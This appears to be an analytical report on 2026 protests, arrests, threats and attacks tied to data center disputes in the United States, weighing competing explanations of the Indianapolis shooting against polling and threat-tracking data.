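The farmer, Darren Blanchard, went to a meeting in Claremore, Oklahoma, on 17 February to speak against Project Mustang, a data center planned by Beale Infrastructure on 225 acres. More than 100 people attended. City leaders had called the meeting to clear up confusion about the project, Tulsa Flyer reported in *Arrest during Claremore data center meeting* (2026). Residents worried about water, electricity bills and noise, and had trouble getting answers. Beale would not speak to local media and had persuaded city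 officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, according to 404 Media's *Farmer Arrested for Speaking Too Long at Datacenter Town Hall*.

Each speaker had three minutes. About 15 seconds after Blanchard reached the limit, city manager John Feary told him his time was up, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oklahoma farmer arrested and jailed for trespassing*, which relied on a video of the meeting. Blanchard argued that interruptions from the audience had taken up several seconds of his time and kept talking. Officers then led him out in handcuffs and took him to the county jail. He ran over by "a few seconds" according to early reports, and by 30 seconds according to later coverage.

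Police said they arrested him for trespassing because he refused to follow the rules after his time ran out. According to AI-Radar's *Arrest During City Council Meeting*, a secondhand account, they also said that officers do not enforce council meeting rules on their own and step in only when a city official tells them to. If that is right, the city decided to remove him, and it could have switched off the microphone instead.

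Blanchard pleaded not guilty in municipal court to a trespassing charge with a $200 penalty, and supporters filled the room, according to OK Energy Today's *Data center opponent draws support after arrest for “speaking too long”* (2026). When he requested public records about the data center and his arrest, Claremore quoted him a fee of $17,125.44. Oklahoma's attorney general told the city to drop the fee and hand over the records promptly, according to 404 Media's *Oklahoma Tells City It Can't Charge $17,125.44 for a Records Request*. There is no report of a verdict or dismissal in the trespassing case.

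### The clapping arrest in Emporia

The Kansas case began on 22 July at a meeting of the Emporia city commission. A developer wanted to build the Flint Hills Digital Campus, a hyperscale data center, on 1,000 acres of prairie. Lux Claridge, a high school physics teacher who lives near the site, had come to speak against it. Claridge, who uses the pronoun "they", clapped during a presentation, and a city commissioner ordered police to remove them.

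Officials said they had already warned the audience not to clap, snap their fingers or otherwise disrupt the meeting, according to Gizmodo's *Teacher Arrested for Clapping Against Data Centers Gets All Charges Dropped*. Claridge does not deny clapping. In 404 Media's interview *Clapping Is a First Amendment Right*, they defended it as free speech and recalled telling officials that "you're going to have to drag me out". That refusal may help explain why police charged them with interfering with an officer as well as disorderly conduct. The city would not release the arrest report, which contains its fuller account of the incident.

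Police held Claridge for eight hours. In August the city dropped both charges and passed the file to the county, 404 Media reported in *Charges Dropped Against Person Who Clapped at a City Data Center Meeting*. The dismissal was "without prejudice", which allows new charges.

Emporia's leaders were dealing with alleged death threats at the same time. The police chief told a local radio station about the threats, and the city cited safety when it moved two August meetings online and canceled public comment at both, according to 404 Media's *City That Arrested Person for Clapping at Data Center Meeting* (2026). Mayor Becky Smith said the threats did not seem to come from residents. Claridge did not doubt that some were credible but asked how many there were and where they came from. "I feel like we're being punished for the actions of outsiders," Claridge said.

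Meeting online was a reasonable response to threats, and Claridge accepted it. The safety case for canceling public comment is much weaker, because residents could have spoken safely by video or telephone. At the first online meeting, on 5 August, the commissioners voted 5 to 0 to ask a judge whether residents' petition to ban large data centers could lawfully go on the ballot. Residents who wanted to comment had to email, telephone or protest outside. The city said it would allow public comment again from 2 September.

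## How commentators explained the shooting

Commentators began explaining the shooting within a day, although police had not identified a suspect. Some saw it as resistance to AI turning violent, and the data center industry blamed its opponents' language. Others treated it as part of a neighborhood's fight over land, or as another threat against an American official. Several writers used more than one of these explanations.

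### Opposition to AI is turning violent

Angelo wrote in Fortune on 7 April that the backlash against AI infrastructure had "just turned violent in Indianapolis". He discussed the attack alongside a poll in which 26% of registered voters viewed AI favorably and 46% negatively. Heatmap called the shooting a possible bellwether, and its reporter expected more attacks on the industry's buildings and people.

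Five months before the shooting, the Soufan Center, a nonprofit that studies extremism and terrorism, warned in *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) that online threats to sabotage data centers were spreading. Clara Broekaert, an analyst at the center, told Heatmap that threatening rhetoric had spiked since early 2024. She said most of it encouraged arson or sabotage, but people were increasingly threatening developers' employees and politicians too.

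Even after the shooting, Broekaert did not expect "a huge uptick in violence against people" and was more worried about sabotage. The American cases reported since then have mostly been threats against people, and the clearest attack on a building happened abroad. In July, Extinction Rebellion activists in the Netherlands threw balloons containing hydrogen peroxide and acetic acid at a Microsoft data center, according to the Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026). It is too early to call her forecast wrong, partly because damage at a remote building site may get less coverage than a death threat to a mayor.

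Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, told Heatmap that violence against technology had several sources. She mentioned left-wing arson at a Tesla factory in Germany, the ecofascist ideas behind the 2019 Christchurch shooting in New Zealand, and individuals with no clear ideology. By June, in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, Abrams (2026) was making the stronger argument that hostility to AI was becoming a worldview that could contribute to violence without being tied to an older ideology. In her account, people lose trust in a government that seems too close to technology companies, and because lawmaking is slow while warnings about AI sound urgent, a few people decide that violence is the only option left.

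Abrams based part of this on Veilleux-Lepage's *AI and the Future of Political Violence* (2026), a study for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. Veilleux-Lepage describes an "accountability gap", in which AI spreads decision-making so widely that nobody can say who made a harmful decision. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) summarizes his prediction that, as executives improve their security, attackers may turn to local officials, who have little protection and whose decisions about particular sites make a distant technology a local matter. Veilleux-Lepage told Newsweek that such officials were "far more exposed than CEOs". The Miami Herald also ran Newsweek's article, as *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026).

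That describes Gibson's position well, since he had no security detail and his address was on a public form. But it isn't needed to explain why someone chose him, because he was the best-known local supporter of the Metrobloks project. Someone angry about Metrobloks had reason to focus on Gibson regardless of how well guarded Sam Altman was, and a man attacked Altman's home four days later anyway. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* also points out that the West Point framework is theoretical and is not meant to predict how often violence will occur.

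Abrams cites the Gibson shooting, the firebombing at Altman's home and a plot against a mixed martial arts event at the White House in June as evidence of an accelerating trend. The firebombing is her strongest example, because the suspect allegedly carried a long document about AI and human extinction. She wrote that "a man" shot at Gibson's house, but nobody has established this.

The White House plot has the weakest connection to AI. Prosecutors say the accused planned to attack the crowd with explosive drones and then shoot people as they fled. The Miami Herald reported that one suspect, aged 19, had joined an online group whose complaints included government corruption, the Jeffrey Epstein files and "data centers taking up all the water in communities". The complaint about data centers may have had little to do with the choice of target, a public event attended by senior officials.

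### Heated and false claims encourage violence

The AI Infrastructure Coalition, a new trade group in Washington that promotes data centers, sent reporters a statement from its co-chairs, former senator Kyrsten Sinema and former congressman Garret Graves. They said local leaders must be able to represent their communities without fear of violence. They also said that opponents were using "increasingly heated and false language" to claim that data centers threatened people's well-being, and that "this rhetoric has consequences."

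A writer for The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, was harsher, calling the shooting "a predictable outcome of escalated alarmism" and asking whether the movement against AI had any limiting principle.

Someone who believes that a building will poison their children has a stronger motive to attack its supporters than someone who expects it to be ugly and noisy. A false claim could therefore be dangerous even if nearly everyone who believes it stays peaceful.

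Heatmap's reporter rejected the accusation of "false language" and replied that data centers can have profound effects on the environment and the cost of living. Brookings, a think tank, found that misinformation often contributes to opposition to data centers, but so do distrust and secretive negotiations that leave residents feeling blindsided. In Indianapolis, the claim that Metrobloks would use 5 million gallons of water a day was wrong, but the neighborhood does have a history of lead contamination.

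Gizmodo's *‘No Data Centers’ Sign Found After Shooting at Indianapolis Politician’s Home* exaggerated how much electricity bills had risen near data centers. Citing Bloomberg, it said they had risen 267% over five years, but Bloomberg's figure was the upper end of the increase in wholesale power prices near data centers. Household bills also include the cost of wires and other charges, and have risen far less.

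The passage that Heatmap quoted from Sinema and Graves does not identify a false claim or anyone who made one. Even if some claims were shown to be false, that would not show that they caused the shooting. Nobody knows what the shooter had read or believed, and an accurate account of lead in the soil could also have made someone furious.

Research on political language gives the coalition's argument limited support. *Fueling the Fire* (Nathan Kalmoe, 2014) reports survey experiments in which mildly violent metaphors, such as politicians promising to "fight", increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. So heated language could plausibly affect a small minority, but Kalmoe measured attitudes rather than attacks and did not test false claims about water or electricity.

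*Tick tock traitor* (Doctor, Keneally and Zoschak, 2026) found that violent online rhetoric against leading US officials more than tripled between 2021 and 2025. But counts of violent posts don't show whether the posts are a cause of violence, a reaction to it, or both. After the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in September 2025, for example, threats against local officials jumped to almost 60 in the month, according to the Bridging Divides Initiative (2025), a Princeton research group that tracks political violence.

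The Soufan Center found that online discussion of data centers surged starting in April 2026 and stayed higher afterward. The Gibson shooting happened that month, so it may have contributed to the surge.

The firebombing is a better example for the Daily Wire's argument, since the suspect's alleged motive was fear of AI. But Abrams pointed out that technology leaders, not just activists, have frightened the public about AI, and quoted Altman's warning to senators that if AI goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". If alarming statements about AI make violence more likely, the industry's leaders share some of the responsibility.

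The Daily Wire asked about a limiting principle, and some groups have set one by rejecting violence, though their statements can't stop an individual from committing it. Protect Martindale Brightwood condemned the violence on the day of the shooting, and according to the Soufan Center, many groups worried about AI distanced themselves from the attack on Altman.

### A local dispute over land and consent

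Much of the reporting from Indianapolis supports a more local explanation. Gizmodo set the attack against residents' complaints about pollution, property values and utility bills. (It also mentioned AI's general unpopularity, so it did not treat the dispute as purely local.)

On this view, the building's use for AI was secondary. A warehouse or factory that threatened to bring the same noise and disturb the same soil might have met much of the same opposition. Julie Bolthouse, a land-use specialist at the Piedmont Environmental Council in Virginia, made a related argument about government decisions, though she was not discussing the shooting. In Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that*, she said a locality will evaluate a data center "the same way they evaluate a Walmart" or a housing development.

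Residents also felt that officials had imposed the decision on them, and people can be angry about that whether or not they use ChatGPT. Gibson effectively ended residents' chance of a council hearing when he promised not to call the petition down, in a statement that WTOP quoted in its report on the attack.

Polling supports this explanation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adult citizens in June and July and found that 61% opposed building a data center near their home, up 12 points in four months. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to affect the country badly over the next 10 years stayed at 39%. If dislike of AI were the main reason for the rising opposition, that share would probably have risen too.

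The subjects of online complaints also fit this explanation. The Soufan Center examined a year of posts about data centers, mostly on X and Reddit, and found that people wrote mainly about electricity and water, but also about jobs, privacy and surveillance. But the center collected posts about data centers rather than AI in general, so its method favored complaints about the buildings.

A local dispute is hard to separate from the national one. The Soufan Center described a "contagion effect", in which stories of dirty water and higher bills in one town lead people elsewhere to oppose projects before construction starts. Demand for AI is also a large part of why developers are proposing so many sites.

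The shooter may not have shared the residents' reasons. It is unclear from the note whether its writer cared about Martindale-Brightwood or saw it as part of a larger fight.

### Threats against officials were already rising

Security specialists saw the shooting as part of a longer history of political violence. *Public Officials Face Violent Threats Like Never Before* (2026), from the security professionals' association ASIS International, opened with the attack on Gibson and then listed the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump, Kirk's assassination, the plan to kidnap Michigan's governor, and the murder of a Minnesota lawmaker and her husband. None of those earlier crimes was about data centers. On this view, Americans had become more willing to threaten officials over all kinds of disputes, most recently over data centers.

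The largest reported increases come from the Impact Project, which collects reports of threats against public servants. ASIS International gave the project's figure for the decade to 2025 as a 2,030% increase, or about 21 times the earlier number. Nextgov's *Threats against public servants increased over 35 times what they were* (2025) gave a much larger multiple. According to Lawfare, the project uses data from other researchers and more than 1,000 news stories. Journalists now cover such threats more closely than they did in 2015, so some of the increase could be due to better reporting.

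The Bridging Divides Initiative (2025) counts incidents against local officials separately, so its figures are more useful for someone in Gibson's position. It recorded more than 600 incidents of threats and harassment in 2024. That was 14% more than in 2023 and 74% more than in 2022, according to *Strategies to Protect Local Elected Officials* (Midthun and Spear, 2026).

The count stopped rising in 2025. The Bridging Divides Initiative had recorded 550 incidents for the year when it added December's data. The first half of the year had more than 250 incidents, 9% more than the same period in 2024, but the second half had roughly 300, down from about 370 in the second half of 2024. The 2024 presidential election probably explains part of the drop, since threats tend to increase in election years.

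These totals can change as researchers find older cases. Of the 40 incidents added in the December update, only 14 had happened that month. A presentation by the initiative's director, Hiller (2026), fairly describes hostility as having stayed high since 2022, with spikes around major events.

The increase is clearer for national politicians. Capitol Police opened 9,474 threat cases involving Congress in 2024, according to CBS News. *To Counter Rising Political Violence, America Needs to Reinforce Its Early Warning*, a Just Security article by members of the Princeton group, reports that the number rose by 58% in 2025, which would put it near 15,000. Threats against federal judges rose from 509 to 562 in the fiscal year but remained below the 630 recorded in 2023.

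There is less data for 2026. Days before the Gibson shooting, Hiller said the risk of political violence had "continued to worsen" that year (Princeton SPIA, 2026). The article in Just Security reported 275 threats against federal judges between October and mid-April, a slightly slower pace than the year before, though the midterm campaign was still to come. Neither source gives a 2026 total for local officials.

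The Princeton data also show that local quarrels are a normal source of threats. The Bridging Divides Initiative reported that "community-specific and personal legal issues" became the main causes again when the spike after Kirk's death faded in October 2025. A fight over a data center can easily fall into that category. The high level of hostility therefore makes an attack on a councilor less surprising, and the Metrobloks dispute explains why Gibson was the target in the first week of April.

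### The incidents side by side

A dispute in Saline Township, Michigan, also belongs in the comparison. Jennifer Zink, the township's treasurer, resigned in May, citing death threats over a 1.4-gigawatt project linked to OpenAI and Oracle. Her board had voted against the rezoning, but construction went ahead after a settlement. The Miami Herald reported one vicious message whose sender hoped board members would die of Lyme disease, though this was a wish rather than a threat.

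In Marshall, Michigan, police warned councilors of a credible death threat nine days after the council passed a one-year moratorium. Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* reported that nobody knew whether the sender supported or opposed data centers. In Salix, Iowa, a town of 300 people, the sheriff investigated violent posts against the town government, which had annexed farmland for a site that Google was considering.

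| Incident | Target | Stated grievance | Suspect | Evidence of motive | Legal outcome reported by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False report, St. Joseph County, Indiana, December 2025 | Councilwoman Amy Drake | None | Tax board member, who denies it | Drake had voted against her reappointment | Charged; no verdict |
| Threat in Troy, Illinois, early 2026 | City officials, contractors or developer's staff | Data center | Local man | Published accounts of his arrest | Arrested; no outcome |
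| Shooting in Indianapolis, 6 April | Councilor Ron Gibson | "No Data Centers" | None identified | Unsigned note and timing | No arrest |
| Firebombing in San Francisco, 10 April | Sam Altman | Human extinction from AI | Daniel Moreno-Gama | Document bearing his name; earlier writing | Pleaded not guilty to state charges; no verdict |
| Gunshot in San Francisco, 12 April | Unclear | None | Two people | None published | Booked; no charges |
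| Online threats in Imperial County, California, April | Unnamed developer | Data center | Man, 22 | Facebook posts, not published | Arrested; no outcome |
| Messages in Dixon, Illinois, May | Tom Demmer, economic development official | Data center | Harley Delander, who denies making a threat | Emails and police statement | Charged; no verdict |
| Text messages in Utah, May | Someone involved in the Stratos project | Data center | Man, 56 | Text messages | Probation in what is almost certainly this case |
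| Threats in Saline Township, Michigan, by May | Township board | Data center | None identified | Treasurer's account | No arrest |
| Plot against White House event, June | Crowd and senior officials | Several, including water use by data centers | Five people charged | Complaints of an online group | Charged; no verdict |
| Posts in Salix, Iowa, May to August | Town government | Data center site | None identified | Posts and mayor's account | Under investigation in August |
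| Threat in Marshall, Michigan, August | City council | Unclear | None identified | None published | Under investigation in August |

The shooting at Gibson's home is the only case in the table in which someone appears to have carried out a physical attack because of a data center. The firebombing was also violent, but its alleged motive was fear of human extinction. The White House plot never took place, and the gunshot near Altman's home may have been unrelated to him. The evidence that data center disputes have led to physical violence in the United States therefore depends heavily on one unsolved crime.

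There is better evidence for threats. Several people allegedly threatened others over data centers in 2026, and one case very probably ended in a sentence. The threats did not always follow a vote in favor of building. The Marshall council had just done what opponents wanted, and Saline Township had first voted no. Those cases count somewhat against the idea that officials can avoid threats by giving opponents more of what they want, but two towns can't refute Abrams's argument, which is about public trust in the long run.

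### What a handful of cases can show

Two attacks within four days are enough to justify better security for people in similar positions, but not to establish a rate, much less a rising one. With so few cases, one person's decision can make a quiet year look violent. Without these two attacks, the list for early 2026 would have consisted mainly of a threat in Illinois and a defamation suit in California.

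To show that opposition was becoming more violent, researchers would need to count the same kinds of incident over several years and compare them with the number of disputes, which has grown quickly. *Anti-Data-Center Revolt Gains Traction* (2026) cites an estimate that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects between May 2024 and March 2025. The Miami Herald reported that the research group Data Center Watch put the figure at $98 billion for March to June 2025 alone. If ten times as many towns argue about data centers, threats will probably increase even if the average opponent is no angrier.

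News coverage creates a similar problem, because after April journalists had a reason to look for threats in data center disputes and to connect them with Indianapolis. An angry email to a town clerk in 2023 might never have reached the national press. Coverage could also understate the number of threats, since many officials don't report them.

Accounts of a new trend also omit some older cases. In 2021, before most Americans had heard of a fight over data centers, Seth Aaron Pendley plotted to attack an Amazon Web Services facility. Gadget Review's *Capitol Police Intelligence Unit Tracks AI Data Center Critics* reports that a Capitol Police intelligence bulletin cited both his case and the Gibson shooting. The police had also collected posts in which people fantasized about political violence, but concluded that none met the standard for actionable threats.

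Police in Philadelphia used similar material. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an intelligence center there had "medium confidence" that regional data centers could face physical or cyber threats, despite "a lack of specific information on plans to target" any of them. The center had found people online discussing arson and explosives, as well as ordinary criticism of data centers' effects on the environment and the economy. The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026) presented the monitoring as surveillance of lawful speech.

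Police can reasonably look into someone who discusses bringing explosives to a data center, but complaints about water bills are almost useless for identifying who might do that. Abrams, who believes the trend is real, also wants investigators to focus on signs of violent intent, because broad surveillance could confirm opponents' suspicions. The Counter Extremism Project suggests looking for a specific target, reconnaissance, the ability to carry out an attack and steps toward one.

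### What online approval measures

Many people online approved of the shooting. Heatmap reported that most comments on the news in a Facebook group called "Say NO to Data Centers" endorsed the attack. The top comment, with almost 640 likes, said "they" should fear "an educated and armed population". When Heatmap's reporter posted on X about the attack, one person replied that as a juror they would vote not guilty.

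These comments are ugly, and an official who reads them has good reason to be frightened. They could also encourage someone already considering violence. Abrams raised this concern when she told Heatmap that such discussions can become echo chambers.

These comments and likes are close to useless as a measure of opinion among opponents. People who comment on a shooting are not typical even of a group dedicated to stopping data centers, whose members are not typical of the public. Someone who disapproves may scroll past. Facebook and X also tend to promote posts that provoke a reaction. Liking a post takes almost no effort, and 640 likes could all come from people who have never attended a zoning hearing.

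In a broader sample, collected over a year of monitoring, the Soufan Center found hundreds of posts and comments with threatening language, a small fraction of all criticism of data centers. Most direct threats of violence were against infrastructure. Many other posts mentioned fire or killing without naming a person or place, and the center judged that most uses of slang such as "luigi-ed", after Luigi Mangione, were not credible threats.

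Tom's Hardware reported in August that monitoring showed threats had "stayed elevated since April". If this refers to the Soufan Center's work, it misreads the finding, which was that the total volume of discussion stayed elevated while threats came in bursts and then faded.

After the firebombing, the Soufan Center found a "limited but notable" number of messages supporting the attacker, far fewer than after the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in 2024. It did not publish a comparable figure for the Gibson shooting.

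### Disliking AI and supporting violence

Polls show that data centers have become unpopular. Support for building them across the United States fell from 65% of voters in March 2025 to about 36% in April 2026, while opposition rose from 14% to 53%, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*. Gallup found that 70% of Americans opposed AI data centers in their local area, including 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans, Grist reported.

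Many Americans also worry about AI itself. In an Economist/YouGov poll that the Miami Herald cited in June, more than 70% said AI was advancing too quickly, including 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats.

None of these questions is about violence. A person can think AI is moving too fast and want Congress to regulate it, or oppose a nearby data center because of the noise while using AI every day. Someone could also excuse an attack on a politician without having any opinion about AI. A pollster would have to ask the same respondents about AI and political violence to find out how many hold both views.

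In a 2025 CBS News poll that did not cover AI, 86% of Americans called political violence unacceptable. Some of the other 14% may have been unsure or had an extreme case in mind, such as resistance to a dictator. Even sincerely approving of violence is very different from committing it, so the 14% is not an estimate of how many people would do so.

Annenberg found that 61% of adult citizens, well over 100 million people, oppose a data center near their home. The table contains about a dozen incidents, and some had little or nothing to do with data centers. Police therefore learn almost nothing about whether a person is dangerous from knowing that the person dislikes data centers. Growing opposition could still increase the number of attacks, because even a tiny share of a larger group may be more people, but the polls can't show whether that has happened.

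Most opponents have turned their anger into ordinary politics. Michigan Public reported that four council members in Festus, Missouri, lost their seats over their support for a $6 billion data center. David Batts, a Vietnam War veteran in rural North Carolina, told his county commissioners, "We will primary you," when they approved one near his home. In March he beat a four-term commissioner in the Democratic primary.
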